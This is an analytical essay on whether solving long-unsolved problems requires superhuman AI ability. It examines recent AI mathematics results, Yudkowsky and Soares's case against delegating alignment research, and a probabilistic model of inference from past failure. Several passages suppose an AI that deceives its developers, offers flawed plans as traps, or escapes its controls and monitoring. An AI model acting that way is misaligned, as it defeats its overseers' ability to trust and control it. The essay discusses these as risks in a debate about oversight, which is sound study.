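# Must an AI system exceed human ability to solve a problem that humans have long failed to solve?

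## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

During 2025 and 2026, AI companies and academic researchers began giving AI systems problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Most came from mathematics, and some of the systems produced solutions that held up when checked. Such cases raise two questions. What must be true of a system that succeeds? And what should the people running it assume beforehand, when all they know is that others have tried and failed?

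One argument for answering yes is that if the most able people in a field have worked on a problem for a generation without solving it, the problem must need more than human ability. Any system that solves it would then have more than human ability, and whoever assigns the task would be asking for a superhuman machine, whether they meant to or not. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on the dangers of AI, use a version of this argument against the hope of handing AI safety research to AI systems. The whole argument depends on the *inference from failure*, the step from "researchers have long failed at this" to "this needs more than human ability".

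That step is hard to judge while its terms are ambiguous. "Ability" can mean talent or manpower, "more than human" has at least three meanings, and an "unsolved" problem may be one that hundreds of people have tried to solve or one that nobody has looked at since 1975.

### Ability and effort

*Ability* is how hard a problem a solver can handle. *Effort* is how much work goes into the problem. For people, the natural unit of effort is the researcher-year. For AI, the units are hours, dollars, tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) or the number of *agents*, AI systems that use tools and take many steps on their own towards a goal someone gave them.

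A strong climber can go up a tall cliff alone in an afternoon. A hundred ordinary climbers could not match her on any stretch of the rock, but with ropes they may still reach the summit in a week. The first few fix a rope up the easiest section, the next party starts from the top of that rope, and others carry up food and hardware. But if the cliff has a smooth overhang with one move that only the strong climber can make, the ropes are useless, because nobody in the group can get past the overhang to fix one. The group can then reach the summit only if someone searching along the base finds a gully that avoids the overhang.

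Effort can replace ability when the work divides into pieces that an ordinary solver can manage, or when many solvers are more likely than one to find an easier method, but not if the solution requires a single step that is too hard for any of them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, he described three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Speed and numbers are ways of supplying effort, while quality is ability. The summary also gives an example in which adding people helps much less than adding speed. Someone thinking ten times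 faster than normal would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit faster than one.

In principle, effort can always substitute for ability, since a person with a pencil and enough paper can work through the steps of any computer program. But this might take longer than the human species will survive. It therefore matters how much effort is needed to make up for a lack of ability, and that amount varies from problem to problem.

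Experts sometimes guess at why a problem went unsolved. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the first half of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, found Balaban's programme very complicated but saw no obvious obstacle in it. He believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". On that view, the field lacked effort. But Witten was speculating, and each of the ten would have needed Balaban's ability, which is a lot to assume.

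Researchers can separate ability from effort in AI systems by holding effort fixed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models the same 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours on each conjecture. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two and the other four models settled none. Because the limits were equal, that difference is one of ability, including the ability to write a proof as computer code, which the test required. GPT-6 Astra then settled three more when the researchers allowed it bigger budgets and repeated tries. The model had not changed, so most of that gain came from effort.

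### Three meanings of "exceeds human capability"

A system is *above the best individual* if it is more capable in its domain than any human expert. It is *above the field's record* if it achieves something that all human work to date has not. It is *above human reach* if it achieves something that humans would not achieve with any realistic amount of further time and effort.

People often confuse these standards, and being above the field's record is by far the easiest to meet. The first solution to any problem is, by definition, above the field's record when it appears. Grigori Perelman was above the field's record when he proved the Poincaré conjecture in the early 2000s, but nobody concluded that his ability was more than human.

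A solution to an open problem need not be impressive. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. It produced five full or partial solutions that apparently no mathematician had found before. The team's experts thought that none of the five would make a research paper by itself and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. They added that the right expert could have solved any of them easily. Saying that an AI system "exceeded human capability" by solving an open problem therefore means only that the problem was open, unless the speaker intends one of the two stronger meanings.

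Exceeding the ability of every individual human does not imply exceeding human reach, or vice versa. A system slightly abler than every living specialist might do nothing that a good team would not have managed by 2040. A million copies of a researcher no abler than an ordinary professor, working day and night without losing interest, might exceed human reach through effort alone, getting results that no realistic human programme would.

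Both claims are hard to test. To place a system above the best individual, we need to know how that person would do on the same problem with comparable effort, and for an unsolved problem we can only guess. The mathematicians who contributed to the open-problems edition of *FrontierMath*, a test for AI systems from the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated how long the person most capable of solving each problem would need to work full time to have a 50% chance of solving it. Their estimates for the pilot set ranged from one to four weeks for the shortest to three to ten years for the longest, though they warned that the figures might be no better than noise. Even the longest estimate is a fraction of one career, which means the contributors thought their unsolved problems were well within human reach.

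To say that a problem is beyond human reach is to claim that people would not have solved it without a machine. Once a machine's solution is public, nobody can test that claim, because mathematicians can no longer approach the problem as if it were unsolved.

### Long-unsolved and neglected problems

A problem is *long-unsolved* if capable people have seriously tried for years to solve it without success, and *neglected* if few have tried. Both kinds are usually called "open", but we can draw inferences from human failure only when the problem is long-unsolved.

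Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website that collects Erdős's problems. Feng and colleagues point out that "open" there means roughly that at least one professional searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. They concluded that their 13 successes had stayed on the open list more because they were obscure than because they were difficult (eight turned out to have solutions in the literature already). Bloom has criticised the use of his list as a benchmark for AI. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the problems AI systems solved were ones mathematicians had forgotten until the website revived them, and that simple modifications of well-known techniques were enough to solve them. The few exceptions include the unit distance conjecture, which was famous in its field and the subject of numerous papers before an OpenAI system disproved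 it in May 2026.

Many problems fall between these two kinds. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI accepts a problem only if someone posed it at least ten years ago and at least two independent teams have worked on it. For the pilot set, contributors estimated how many mathematicians had made a serious attempt at each problem, and their estimates ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. A hundred serious attempts is a lot in pure mathematics but very few in a field such as drug development. Epoch AI notes that most of these problems have never had industrial-scale resources behind them.

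A problem's age and fame don't reliably show how much effort people have put into solving it. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of the prime numbers in 1859, and it became the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. Yet many experts spent little time working on it directly because they saw no clear path to a solution, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Counting all the years since 1859 as years of failed attempts would therefore overstate the effort. But experts who don't try a problem because they see no way to solve it are still judging it to be difficult, and they may be right.

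### Checkable problems

A problem is *checkable* if people can test a proposed solution far more easily than they can find one. One of Epoch AI's problems asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetry, the group M23. A computer can quickly check whether a given polynomial qualifies, but no known technique, including large-scale search, produces one. Often a program can confirm that an object works but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI guesses that at least a tenth of its problems, and perhaps up to 40%, have no solution of the kind it asks for. Failing to solve one of those is not evidence about a system's ability.

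With a reliable checker, a solver can make up for limited ability by making more attempts. It can be wrong ten thousand times, discard the errors and keep the one answer that passes. Without a reliable checker, somebody has to read all ten thousand. Feng's team faced this problem on a smaller scale. Mathematicians had to examine the candidate solutions to find the errors, and of the 200 that the team could definitely mark right or wrong, 137 had fundamental flaws.

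Most mathematics is written in prose, which only experts can judge, and judging it is slow. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof in which thirty referees reviewed 39 AI-written proofs, with two or three assigned to each, and their verdicts were still partly subjective.

The main way round this is *Lean*, software that checks every logical step of a proof written as code, which makes a general theorem nearly as checkable as a polynomial. On November 20th, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean code, which he had worked out with the company's Claude model. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the software and its mathematical library, certified the proof a day later, as their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records. By then, according to Hindustan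 Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge had admitted that he did not yet fully understand the proof.

With Lean, people only have to confirm that the code states the theorem they care about. For the Riemann hypothesis that was fairly easy, because experts had already vetted the statement in Lean's library and two separate tools confirmed that the proof matched it. It is not always so easy. Feng and colleagues counted 63 technically correct answers among Aletheia's output, but 50 of them answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. A formal checker would not have caught these, because their logic was correct.

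The problems at the far end are those where experts cannot agree whether an answer is right. One of them, the alignment problem, is why the inference from failure matters so much to AI safety. *Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, and the alignment problem is how to do this for systems much more capable than humans. No program can check a proposed solution to it the way Lean checks a proof. *Superalignment* is the plan of using AI systems to do the research needed to align much more capable ones.

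### Who needs the answer

Forecasters of AI progress reasonably treat solved open problems as signs of capability, because a model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that no one had solved. Epoch AI reasons that systems able to solve problems that have resisted significant human effort might be moving toward "superhuman research taste in general", where taste means skill at choosing the right direction to pursue. But it cautions that mathematics may be unusually easy for machines because it is so formal, as chess and Go turned out to be. It adds that a forgotten result may already have contained most of the solution, or that what looks like insight may have come from heavy computation on a supercomputer.

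How far success in mathematics carries over to other fields also depends on the kind of system that achieved it. A *general-purpose model* is a model trained for many kinds of task. A chess program only plays chess, so its wins are weak evidence of ability at anything else.

The evidence has been hard to interpret, even over a few months. Early in 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt said in an Epoch AI interview, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, that the open problems AI had helped to solve by then were about as hard as a medium or easy question from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A few months later the unit distance conjecture was settled, and Bloom wrote of a watershed. But in July the overview in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* still said that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and that no system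 had yet built new theory to solve a problem.

Developers have to decide earlier and with less information. On September 1st, 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents, running on an unreleased model, to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The agents produced a claimed solution to the one about fluid flow. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, as saying afterwards, "We didn't expect it to solve any." OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that the company kept the same safeguards, including monitoring and isolation, that it applies to all evaluations of its frontier models.

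Whether those safeguards were right depends on which kind of "more than human" a success would establish. If success shows only that a system has surpassed what the field has achieved, the problem's difficulty is no reason for extra precautions. If only a system far abler than any mathematician could have succeeded, then OpenAI had started running such a system on the assumption that it would fail.

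## The argument that only a superhuman system could succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares made the best-known version of the argument, which is about alignment, in reply to a plan from OpenAI. In 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", as quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Leike and Sutskever explained that existing methods relied on people supervising AI, and that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

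In the chapter *An Alchemy, Not a Science* of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a weak form of superalignment, in which AI systems help people with parts of the research, from a strong form, in which the AI has to solve the alignment problem itself. They argue that the AI needed for the strong form "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy" (p. 190). They write that a merely human-level AI could not solve the problem, and would admit this if it were honest. In their view, success would take "an AI smart enough to exceed humanity's geniuses", and nobody should build or trust such an AI before solving alignment.

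The argument poses a dilemma. An AI that is no more capable than people will fail as they have. If it is more capable than the best of them, it might succeed, but its developers would have no good reason to believe its answers.

In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that a developer could successfully aim for human-level intelligence, which he described as a narrow range at best. He argued that a developer who undershot it would get a useless system, and one who overshot it might not notice. He also questioned whether "human-level" means anything, since an AI's strengths and weaknesses differ so much from a person's.

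The team later collapsed, but in the book's online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Anthropic now seems to treat having AIs solve the problem as a central part of its strategy. They add a second objection, that the people judging the AI's work could not tell a correct solution from a mistaken one, or an honest one from a trap. The field already struggles to tell good plans from bad ones, they say, even though all the planners are human, none of them is trying to fool the others, and they have years to think. If developers kept sending an AI back for new ideas until they could find no flaw, they might only end up with ideas too complicated for them to see the flaws in.

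### The earlier argument about weak systems

Yudkowsky made a related argument earlier in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. AGI is roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can.

Yudkowsky expects that two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world with an AGI, five others will be able to as well. A careful developer who builds only a weak, harmless system does nothing to stop the others. He concludes that somebody has to use an AGI for a *pivotal act*, his term for something that stops everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He says he would not really recommend this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be.

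He concludes that a developer cannot get safety by keeping the system weak. In item 5 he points out that a sponge is very safe, but that building one won't stop anybody else from building something dangerous. In item 6 he writes, "It's not enough to be able to align a weak system", and he ends item 7 with "There are no pivotal weak acts." In his view, the builders of a useful system would have to run something that could kill everybody and rely on its design to prevent that. In item 9 he compares such a system to a nuclear core that melts down unless its operators actively maintain it.

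He also doesn't think that practice or inspection would make the system safe. Developers can't let an AI fail a million times at burning GPUs while it learns, so its skill and good behaviour would have to carry over from safe training tasks to a dangerous one it had never tried (item 11). The AI would be useful only because it had worked out things about the world that its operators didn't know, so they could not read its plan and foresee all the consequences (item 30).

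In this version, the danger comes from the scale of the act. Burning every GPU, unlike proving a theorem, means operating in the physical world against owners who would object. So *AGI Ruin* argues that some tasks need dangerous systems, but it gives no reason to think a problem is one of them just because it is intellectually hard and unsolved.

Yudkowsky concludes that there is no pivotal act a weak system could carry out, because people have looked for one and haven't found it. In *On AGI Ruin*, Mowshowitz agreed with most of Yudkowsky's list but was less sure of this claim. He suggested that many failed attempts can be surprisingly weak evidence that something is impossible, because the people making them share the same blind spots. He also thought that anyone who did find such an act might have good reasons to keep quiet about it, and that people might manage one without an AGI.

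### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky was writing about preventing catastrophe in 2022 and, with Soares, about alignment in 2025. To cover any long-unsolved problem, including a conjecture in mathematics, the argument needs a more general form:

1. Able people have long tried to solve the problem and have failed.
2. So the problem needs more than human ability.
3. So a system that solves it is abler than humans in that domain.
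4. Such a system also has abilities that make it dangerous.
5. Nobody can show beforehand that the system is safe, so nobody should assign it the task.

Premises 3 and 4 describe a system that succeeds. If premise 2 is true, a system of ordinary human ability will fail, and its failure will not be dangerous in the way premise 4 describes. Assigning the task is then either pointless or dangerous, as in the dilemma on page 190. But a developer may not know beforehand which it will be. OpenAI, for example, did not know this about the Millennium Prize problems.

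The essay *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* gives an unusually direct version of premise 2. "Bootstrapping" means using slightly superhuman AI to align far more capable AI. According to the essay, companies that plan to do this are admitting defeat, because even though they don't know how hard the problem is, they would not hand it over unless they thought it was too hard for them. This argument infers difficulty from what the developers expect, not from how long anyone has tried. The inference is weak unless we know why they are handing the work over, since a company may give an AI work that its own staff could do because the AI is faster or cheaper. Leike and Sutskever did concede a limit on people's ability to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, but they did not say that people lacked the ability to do alignment research.

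### What "more than human" means at each step

Premises 2, 3 and 4 all compare something with human ability, but the standard of comparison can change from one premise to the next while the words stay the same. Premise 1 implies only that a solver would exceed what the field has achieved so far. Premise 3 requires the system to exceed the best individual. Premise 4 is easiest to believe of a system that exceeds anything humans could achieve. If the standard rises in this way, each step looks reasonable by itself, but the argument moves from a fact about the history of a problem to a claim about a machine that nobody could control.

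If "more than human" means only above the field's record throughout the argument, premises 2 and 3 are true by definition, but premise 4 is false. Aletheia's minor results on Erdős problems also went beyond the record, and they were no sign of danger, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

If the phrase means above the best individual, premise 2 is a substantive claim. It is true only if the problem went unsolved because nobody was able enough, rather than because too few people worked on it or they all looked in the wrong place. How strongly a history of failure supports this depends on how hard people tried and what else could explain the failure. Premise 4 is also open to doubt on this reading, since chess programs have been better than the best human player for decades without endangering anyone. To get from superiority in one domain to danger, the argument needs a further premise, either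 that the domain itself is dangerous or that the ability would spread to other domains. Yudkowsky thinks ability does spread, and says in item 8 of *AGI Ruin* that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones. The conclusion might therefore hold for some problems and some kinds of system, but each case would need its own argument.

Reading the phrase as above human reach makes premise 4 much stronger, since people would probably struggle to oversee or contain a system that outdid everything they could achieve together. But it also makes premise 2 much harder to support, because forty years of failure do not show that people would keep failing for the next hundred. Yudkowsky himself does not claim that alignment is above human reach, at least given enough time. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that none of the difficulties he lists would be impossible for "merely human science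 and engineering" with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if we had a textbook from a century in the future.

He illustrates this with an example from the history of machine learning. An artificial neuron adds up its inputs and passes the total, x, through an *activation function*, which determines its output. For the field's first decades, most networks used sigmoid functions, S-shaped curves that work badly in networks with many layers. Researchers later switched to a much simpler function called ReLU, or max(x, 0), which returns x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Ordinary researchers took decades to discover this simple formula, test it and make it popular. The example counts against premise 2 because the problem went unsolved for a long time but did not take more than human ability to solve.

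This does not quite contradict page 190. Whether a problem is beyond human reach depends on how much more time and effort people can realistically spend on it. Mathematicians could easily spend another century on a conjecture, but Yudkowsky thinks alignment researchers don't have that long because developers are racing each other. If the deadline is part of the problem, alignment may be beyond human reach even though people would solve it given more time.

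That defense of premise 2 has a drawback, because a shortage of time is a shortage of effort, and more effort might make up for it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* applies this idea when it suggests that developers could run 10,000 copies of trustworthy human-level researchers at ten times human speed. The wording on page 190 does not settle whether Yudkowsky and Soares would accept more effort as a substitute for greater ability. An AI that exceeds "humanity's geniuses" might be more capable than each of them, or it might achieve more than all of them could together, however long they worked. A large team of human-level AIs might meet the second standard without meeting the first.

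### How much rests on past failure

Yudkowsky and Soares use past failure as evidence. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the skill needed to solve alignment "looks high". They argue that people who try to solve the problem directly tend to propose solutions that require a much better understanding of intelligence and how to build it, and that scientists have made only a little progress towards that understanding in seventy years.

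The second reason is a loose inference from failure. Artificial intelligence has been a field for about seventy years, but for most of that time hardly anybody in it worked on how to align a machine smarter than its makers. The field has failed to understand intelligence, which is evidence about alignment only if alignment needs the same understanding, so the second reason depends heavily on the first.

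Yudkowsky's low opinion of alignment research makes its failure even harder to interpret. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that the field of AI safety does not seem to him to be remotely productive. If he is right, alignment looks partly neglected, and the lack of results may be due more to the state of the field than to the difficulty of the problem. It is hard to hold both that almost nobody has done useful work on alignment and that the failure of this work shows that alignment is beyond human ability.

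Most of the case for thinking alignment is hard doesn't depend on past failures to solve it. *IABIED Book Review*, a summary of the book's arguments and the replies to them, traces the authors' pessimism to three beliefs: that human values are a tiny target among all the goals an AI might have, that current training methods are too imprecise to hit it, and that alignment shares the features that make space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems hard to engineer.

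Yudkowsky puts the most stress on the lack of a safe second try. People usually solve hard problems after many failed attempts. He argues that a serious mistake with an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to try again, and that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over. In item 3 of *AGI Ruin*, he says that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from having no second try. He adds in item 4 that either a deadline with unlimited retries or a single try with unlimited time would be a terrible challenge by historical standards, and he expects humanity to face both constraints together.

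*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* separates the difficulty of alignment from the consequences of failure. The essay assumes for the sake of argument that the problem is easy, and still concludes that people would probably die. Nobody knows what an AI assistant for alignment research would be like, and nobody can tell whether the work is going well. A failure would also be fatal, whereas an engineer who builds a bad steam engine can usually build another.

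Yudkowsky's objection to delegating alignment doesn't always depend on the AI being more capable than people. In a comment in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he considers an AI playing the part of a thinker at his own level who does a thousand years' worth of thinking. If it is hard to get trustworthy work out of that AI, he writes, the plan to have AIs do our alignment homework "fails on the first step". This AI would surpass a human only in how much thinking it does, and his objection is that nobody could rely on what it produced.

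If someone proved that a large team of human-level researchers could solve alignment, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to give up one half of their dilemma, the claim that a human-level AI could not solve it. They would still have the objection that developers can't tell whether such a system is honestly trying to solve it. So premises 1 and 2 matter less to their case about alignment than the quotation from page 190 suggests.

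### Alignment compared with a mathematical conjecture

Premise 5 is unusually strong when the assigned problem is alignment. To show that a system more capable than themselves was safe, developers would first need a reliable way to make such systems pursue what people intend, or at least to check that they do. But that method is what they want the system to discover. Yudkowsky makes this point in another comment, where he says that the textbook from the future would let people build a trustworthy AI of this kind, but that people who had the textbook would not need the AI.

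Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan because it is circular, so the circularity is a flaw in the plan, not in their argument. But the plan is circular only if being able to trust the assistant takes the same knowledge as aligning the much more capable systems that would come later. If an easier method would work for an assistant that is only slightly more capable than people, or no more capable, developers could start there. Critics of the book think such a method might exist. Vaniver, a commenter on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, replied that a plan which starts with a trustworthy AI researcher has already assumed a solution to alignment.

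Using a superhuman system to prove a mathematical conjecture is not circular, because developers don't need the proof to judge whether the system is safe. They can study the system in other ways, by testing it on other tasks or limiting what it can reach, but they may not learn enough. If the system is much more capable than they are, they can't be sure what it will do on any task while alignment remains unsolved.

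That is a reason not to build or run such a system at all, but it gives no special reason to withhold the conjecture from it. If a company already has a system that can deceive its staff and escape its controls, the danger is nearly the same whether or not the system works on the mathematics problem. The choice of task matters more if the company builds a stronger system to solve the problem, or gives an existing one far more computing power and freedom than it would otherwise have. The task and the system are harder to separate in alignment, because under superalignment developers build the system to work on alignment.

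The second objection in the online supplement, that people could not tell a right answer from a wrong one, is also largely answered, because people can check a proof written in Lean without trusting the system that wrote it. Yudkowsky's claim in item 30 of *AGI Ruin*, that no output is both checkable by people and powerful enough to save the world, does not apply to a proof that only has to settle a conjecture.

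A failed proof does little harm in itself, but mathematicians can discard it and try again only if the system that produced it was not dangerous. When Yudkowsky says there is no second try, he means that people would not survive running an unaligned system at a dangerous level of ability, whatever it was working on. Pointing out that proofs can be retried therefore does not answer somebody who already accepts premise 4.

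But premise 4 is also harder to support for mathematics. An AI that solved alignment would have to understand how AI systems come to have their goals and why they might deceive the people who train them, and it would probably understand a good deal about itself and its developers. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore point to the subject matter when they argue that such an AI would be capable of strategy and deception. A proof about prime numbers requires no knowledge of that kind. Anyone who argues that the system is dangerous has to show that the problem requires extraordinary ability, and that a system with such ability in mathematics would have other abilities as a result. If we know only that mathematicians have failed to solve the problem, their failure is the only evidence for the first claim.

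## What long failure shows about how hard a problem is

Long failure does not show that a problem needs more than human ability, because people have solved problems after decades of failure. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists Burnside's conjecture about finite groups as open from 1902 to 1962, Heawood's conjecture about colouring maps on curved surfaces from 1890 to 1968, and the Weil conjectures from 1949 to 1973.

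So premise 1 does not entail premise 2. But a list of solved problems can't show how often the inference from failure goes wrong, because people managed to solve everything on it. A conjecture that needs more than human ability would still be open, but so would one that somebody will prove next year, and nobody could tell them apart by age alone. Long failure could still be evidence for premise 2 without proving it.

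### Three problems that people solved late

Pierre de Fermat claimed in 1637 that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nobody proved it for 358 years, and the proof Andrew Wiles published used mathematics that did not exist in Fermat's time, as Communications of the ACM notes.

For most of those years, mathematicians lacked a connection between the problem and another part of mathematics. In 1984 Gerhard Frey linked any counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem with a peculiar elliptic curve (a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation). He suspected that this curve would violate the modularity conjecture, which pairs every such curve with a highly symmetric function called a modular form. Kenneth Ribet proved him right in 1986. After that, a proof of the modularity conjecture for the relevant curves would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician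 Henri Darmon calls the connection "seemingly serendipitous".

A tool was still missing. According to the citation for Wiles's Abel Prize (2016), mathematicians at the time widely believed that the modularity conjecture was "completely inaccessible". Wiles happened to be an expert in both of the areas he needed (ThatsMaths, *Andrew Wiles wins 2016 Abel Prize*, 2016). He worked alone for seven years and invented a technique, modularity lifting, then needed another year and the help of his former student Richard Taylor to repair a gap in the proof. The route that worked had been known for only about the last ten of the 358 years, so the earlier failures are weak evidence of how hard the problem was for someone who knew that route.

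In Yitang Zhang's case, the experts knew what was missing from the proof but could not supply it. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. For a long time nobody could show even that infinitely many pairs differ by less than some fixed number. In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım proved that this weaker statement would follow if a quantity called the level of distribution, which measures how soon the primes start to show certain regularities, were any amount above ½. Mathematicians had proved only that it was at least ½. The three wrote that they appeared to be "within a hair's breadth" of the result, and other specialists worked hard to close the gap. "The big experts in the area tried and failed," the number theorist Andrew Granville says in Quanta Magazine's *Unheralded Mathematician Bridges the Prime Gap* (2013).

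Zhang was a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire. He thought about the problem for three years without making progress. Then, in July 2012, he saw that he could filter candidate primes using only numbers with no large prime factors. This filtered less well than the full method but gave him enough flexibility to get past the obstacle. The next year he proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million.

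Zhang's success took talent as well as patience. John Friedlander gives three reasons for it in *Prime Numbers*. Two are features of the problem that made older results easier to adapt, and the third is that "Zhang is very talented." Friedlander refereed the paper and had helped develop the older results in the 1980s.

But within months James Maynard and Terence Tao separately found a simpler proof. They used a many-dimensional version of a weighting scheme, which Atle Selberg had introduced long before and barely used. Maynard's proof did not need the level of distribution to be above ½. The experts' failures to get past ½ between 2005 and 2013 were good evidence that this approach was hard, but much weaker evidence that the problem itself was.

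Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture is a stranger case, because he needed no new tool. A Boolean function turns a string of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. Its sensitivity is the largest number of digits in any one input that would each flip the output if changed alone. The conjecture was that sensitivity could not be vastly smaller than the other standard measures of a function's complexity. In 1992 Craig Gotsman and Nati Linial reduced this to the question of whether any set of more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube must include a corner joined by edges to many others in the set.

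*Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Huang, 2019) showed that some corner must have at least √n such neighbours. Huang started from the standard matrix for the cube, a table with a 1 for each pair of corners that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair. He changed some of the 1s to −1s so that the square of the matrix equals n times the identity matrix. Half of the new matrix's eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix, are then √n and the other half are −√n. A 200-year-old theorem of Cauchy's implies that if we keep only the rows and columns for more than half of the corners, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n. That is possible only if some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours.

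Scott Aaronson, in *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, says that he understood the proof in about half an hour. He had spent weeks on the conjecture, and many of the best people in the field had spent months. By his account, the basic ingredients had all been available since the early 1990s. A professor who had also tried to prove the conjecture told the Institute for Advanced Study that people failed partly because it has so many equivalent forms, each with its own line of attack. Researchers had not focused on the right one.

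When the computer scientist Claire Mathieu received Huang's paper, she expected to understand nothing. She told Quanta Magazine (*Decades-Old Computer Science Conjecture Solved in Two Pages*, 2019) that she thought the proof of a well-known problem that had been open for thirty years would probably be either very long or very deep. Her guess was reasonable but wrong, as the proof took only two pages.

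Thirty years of failure also involved less work than it sounds. Huang estimated that he had thought about the problem, on and off, for hundreds of hours, according to Emory University's *Emory mathematician ignites acclaim for one of year's top discoveries* (2020). Aaronson put the whole community's combined search at "years or decades", which ten people working full time would do in a few years.

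### Failure as a calculation

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a simple way to reason about such cases, in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He assumes that researchers solve a problem completely once they have spent a threshold amount of effort, D, on it, and not at all before then. If we don't know D even to within a factor of ten, he suggests treating it as roughly *log-uniform*, meaning that D is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000, and so on up to some maximum, b.

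Suppose that researchers have spent an amount of effort z in vain. Their failure rules out every value of D below z, and what remains is a range from z to b. On a logarithmic scale that range has length ln(b/z). If they carry on until their total effort is k times z, they cover a stretch of length ln k, so:

chance of success by total effort kz = ln k / ln(b/z)

If b is 10,000 times z, ten times the effort gives a 25% chance of success and a hundred times gives 50%. The more work people have already done without success, the less they can expect from another year of it. But this only makes the problem look like it needs more work. The formula assumes that enough human effort will eventually solve it, and Cotton-Barratt says of a similar model that some problems will turn out to be impossible.

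To test premise 2, we have to allow for the possibility that no amount of human-level effort will suffice. Suppose we give that a 20% chance before anyone starts work. For the other 80%, let D lie between 1 and 5 million researcher-years, the upper limit being what 50,000 people would do in a century. Researchers then spend 500 researcher-years in vain, equivalent to ten people working for fifty years. It is easiest to follow the effect by imagining 1,000 problems of this kind:

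1. At the start, 200 of the problems are beyond any amount of human-level effort and 800 are not.
2. The range from 1 to 5 million covers about 6.7 powers of ten, and the part above 500 covers 4 of them. So 4/6.7 of the 800 solvable problems, or about 478, are still unsolved after 500 researcher-years.
3. That leaves 678 unsolved problems, of which 200 are beyond human-level effort. The chance has risen from 20% to about 30%.
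4. Ten times the effort would solve a quarter of the 478, or about 119. Out of 678, that is a chance of about 18%.

Five hundred researcher-years of failure therefore raise the probability by only ten percentage points, because failure was likely anyway. It was certain if the problem was beyond human-level effort, and it had a 60% chance if the problem merely needed a lot of work. Raising the probability from 20% to 90% by counting failures alone would take about 3.3 million researcher-years of failure.

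The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table after the first changes one assumption and leaves the others unchanged.

| Assumption | Chance that no human-level effort suffices, after the failure | Chance that ten times the effort succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 30% | 18% |
| Starting chance of 5% | 8% | 23% |
| Starting chance of 50% | 63% | 9% |
| D at most 50,000 | 37% | 31% |
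| D at most 5 billion | 26% | 11% |
| D at least 100 | 23% | 19% |
| 5 researcher-years in vain | 22% | 13% |
| 50,000 researcher-years in vain | 46% | 27% |

The probability someone gives premise 2 before considering the record of failure matters most. Two people who start at 5% and 50% will still disagree greatly after seeing the same 500 years of failed effort. Anyone who is confident of premise 2 must therefore have been fairly confident of it already, or have other evidence, such as an argument about what a solution would have to involve.

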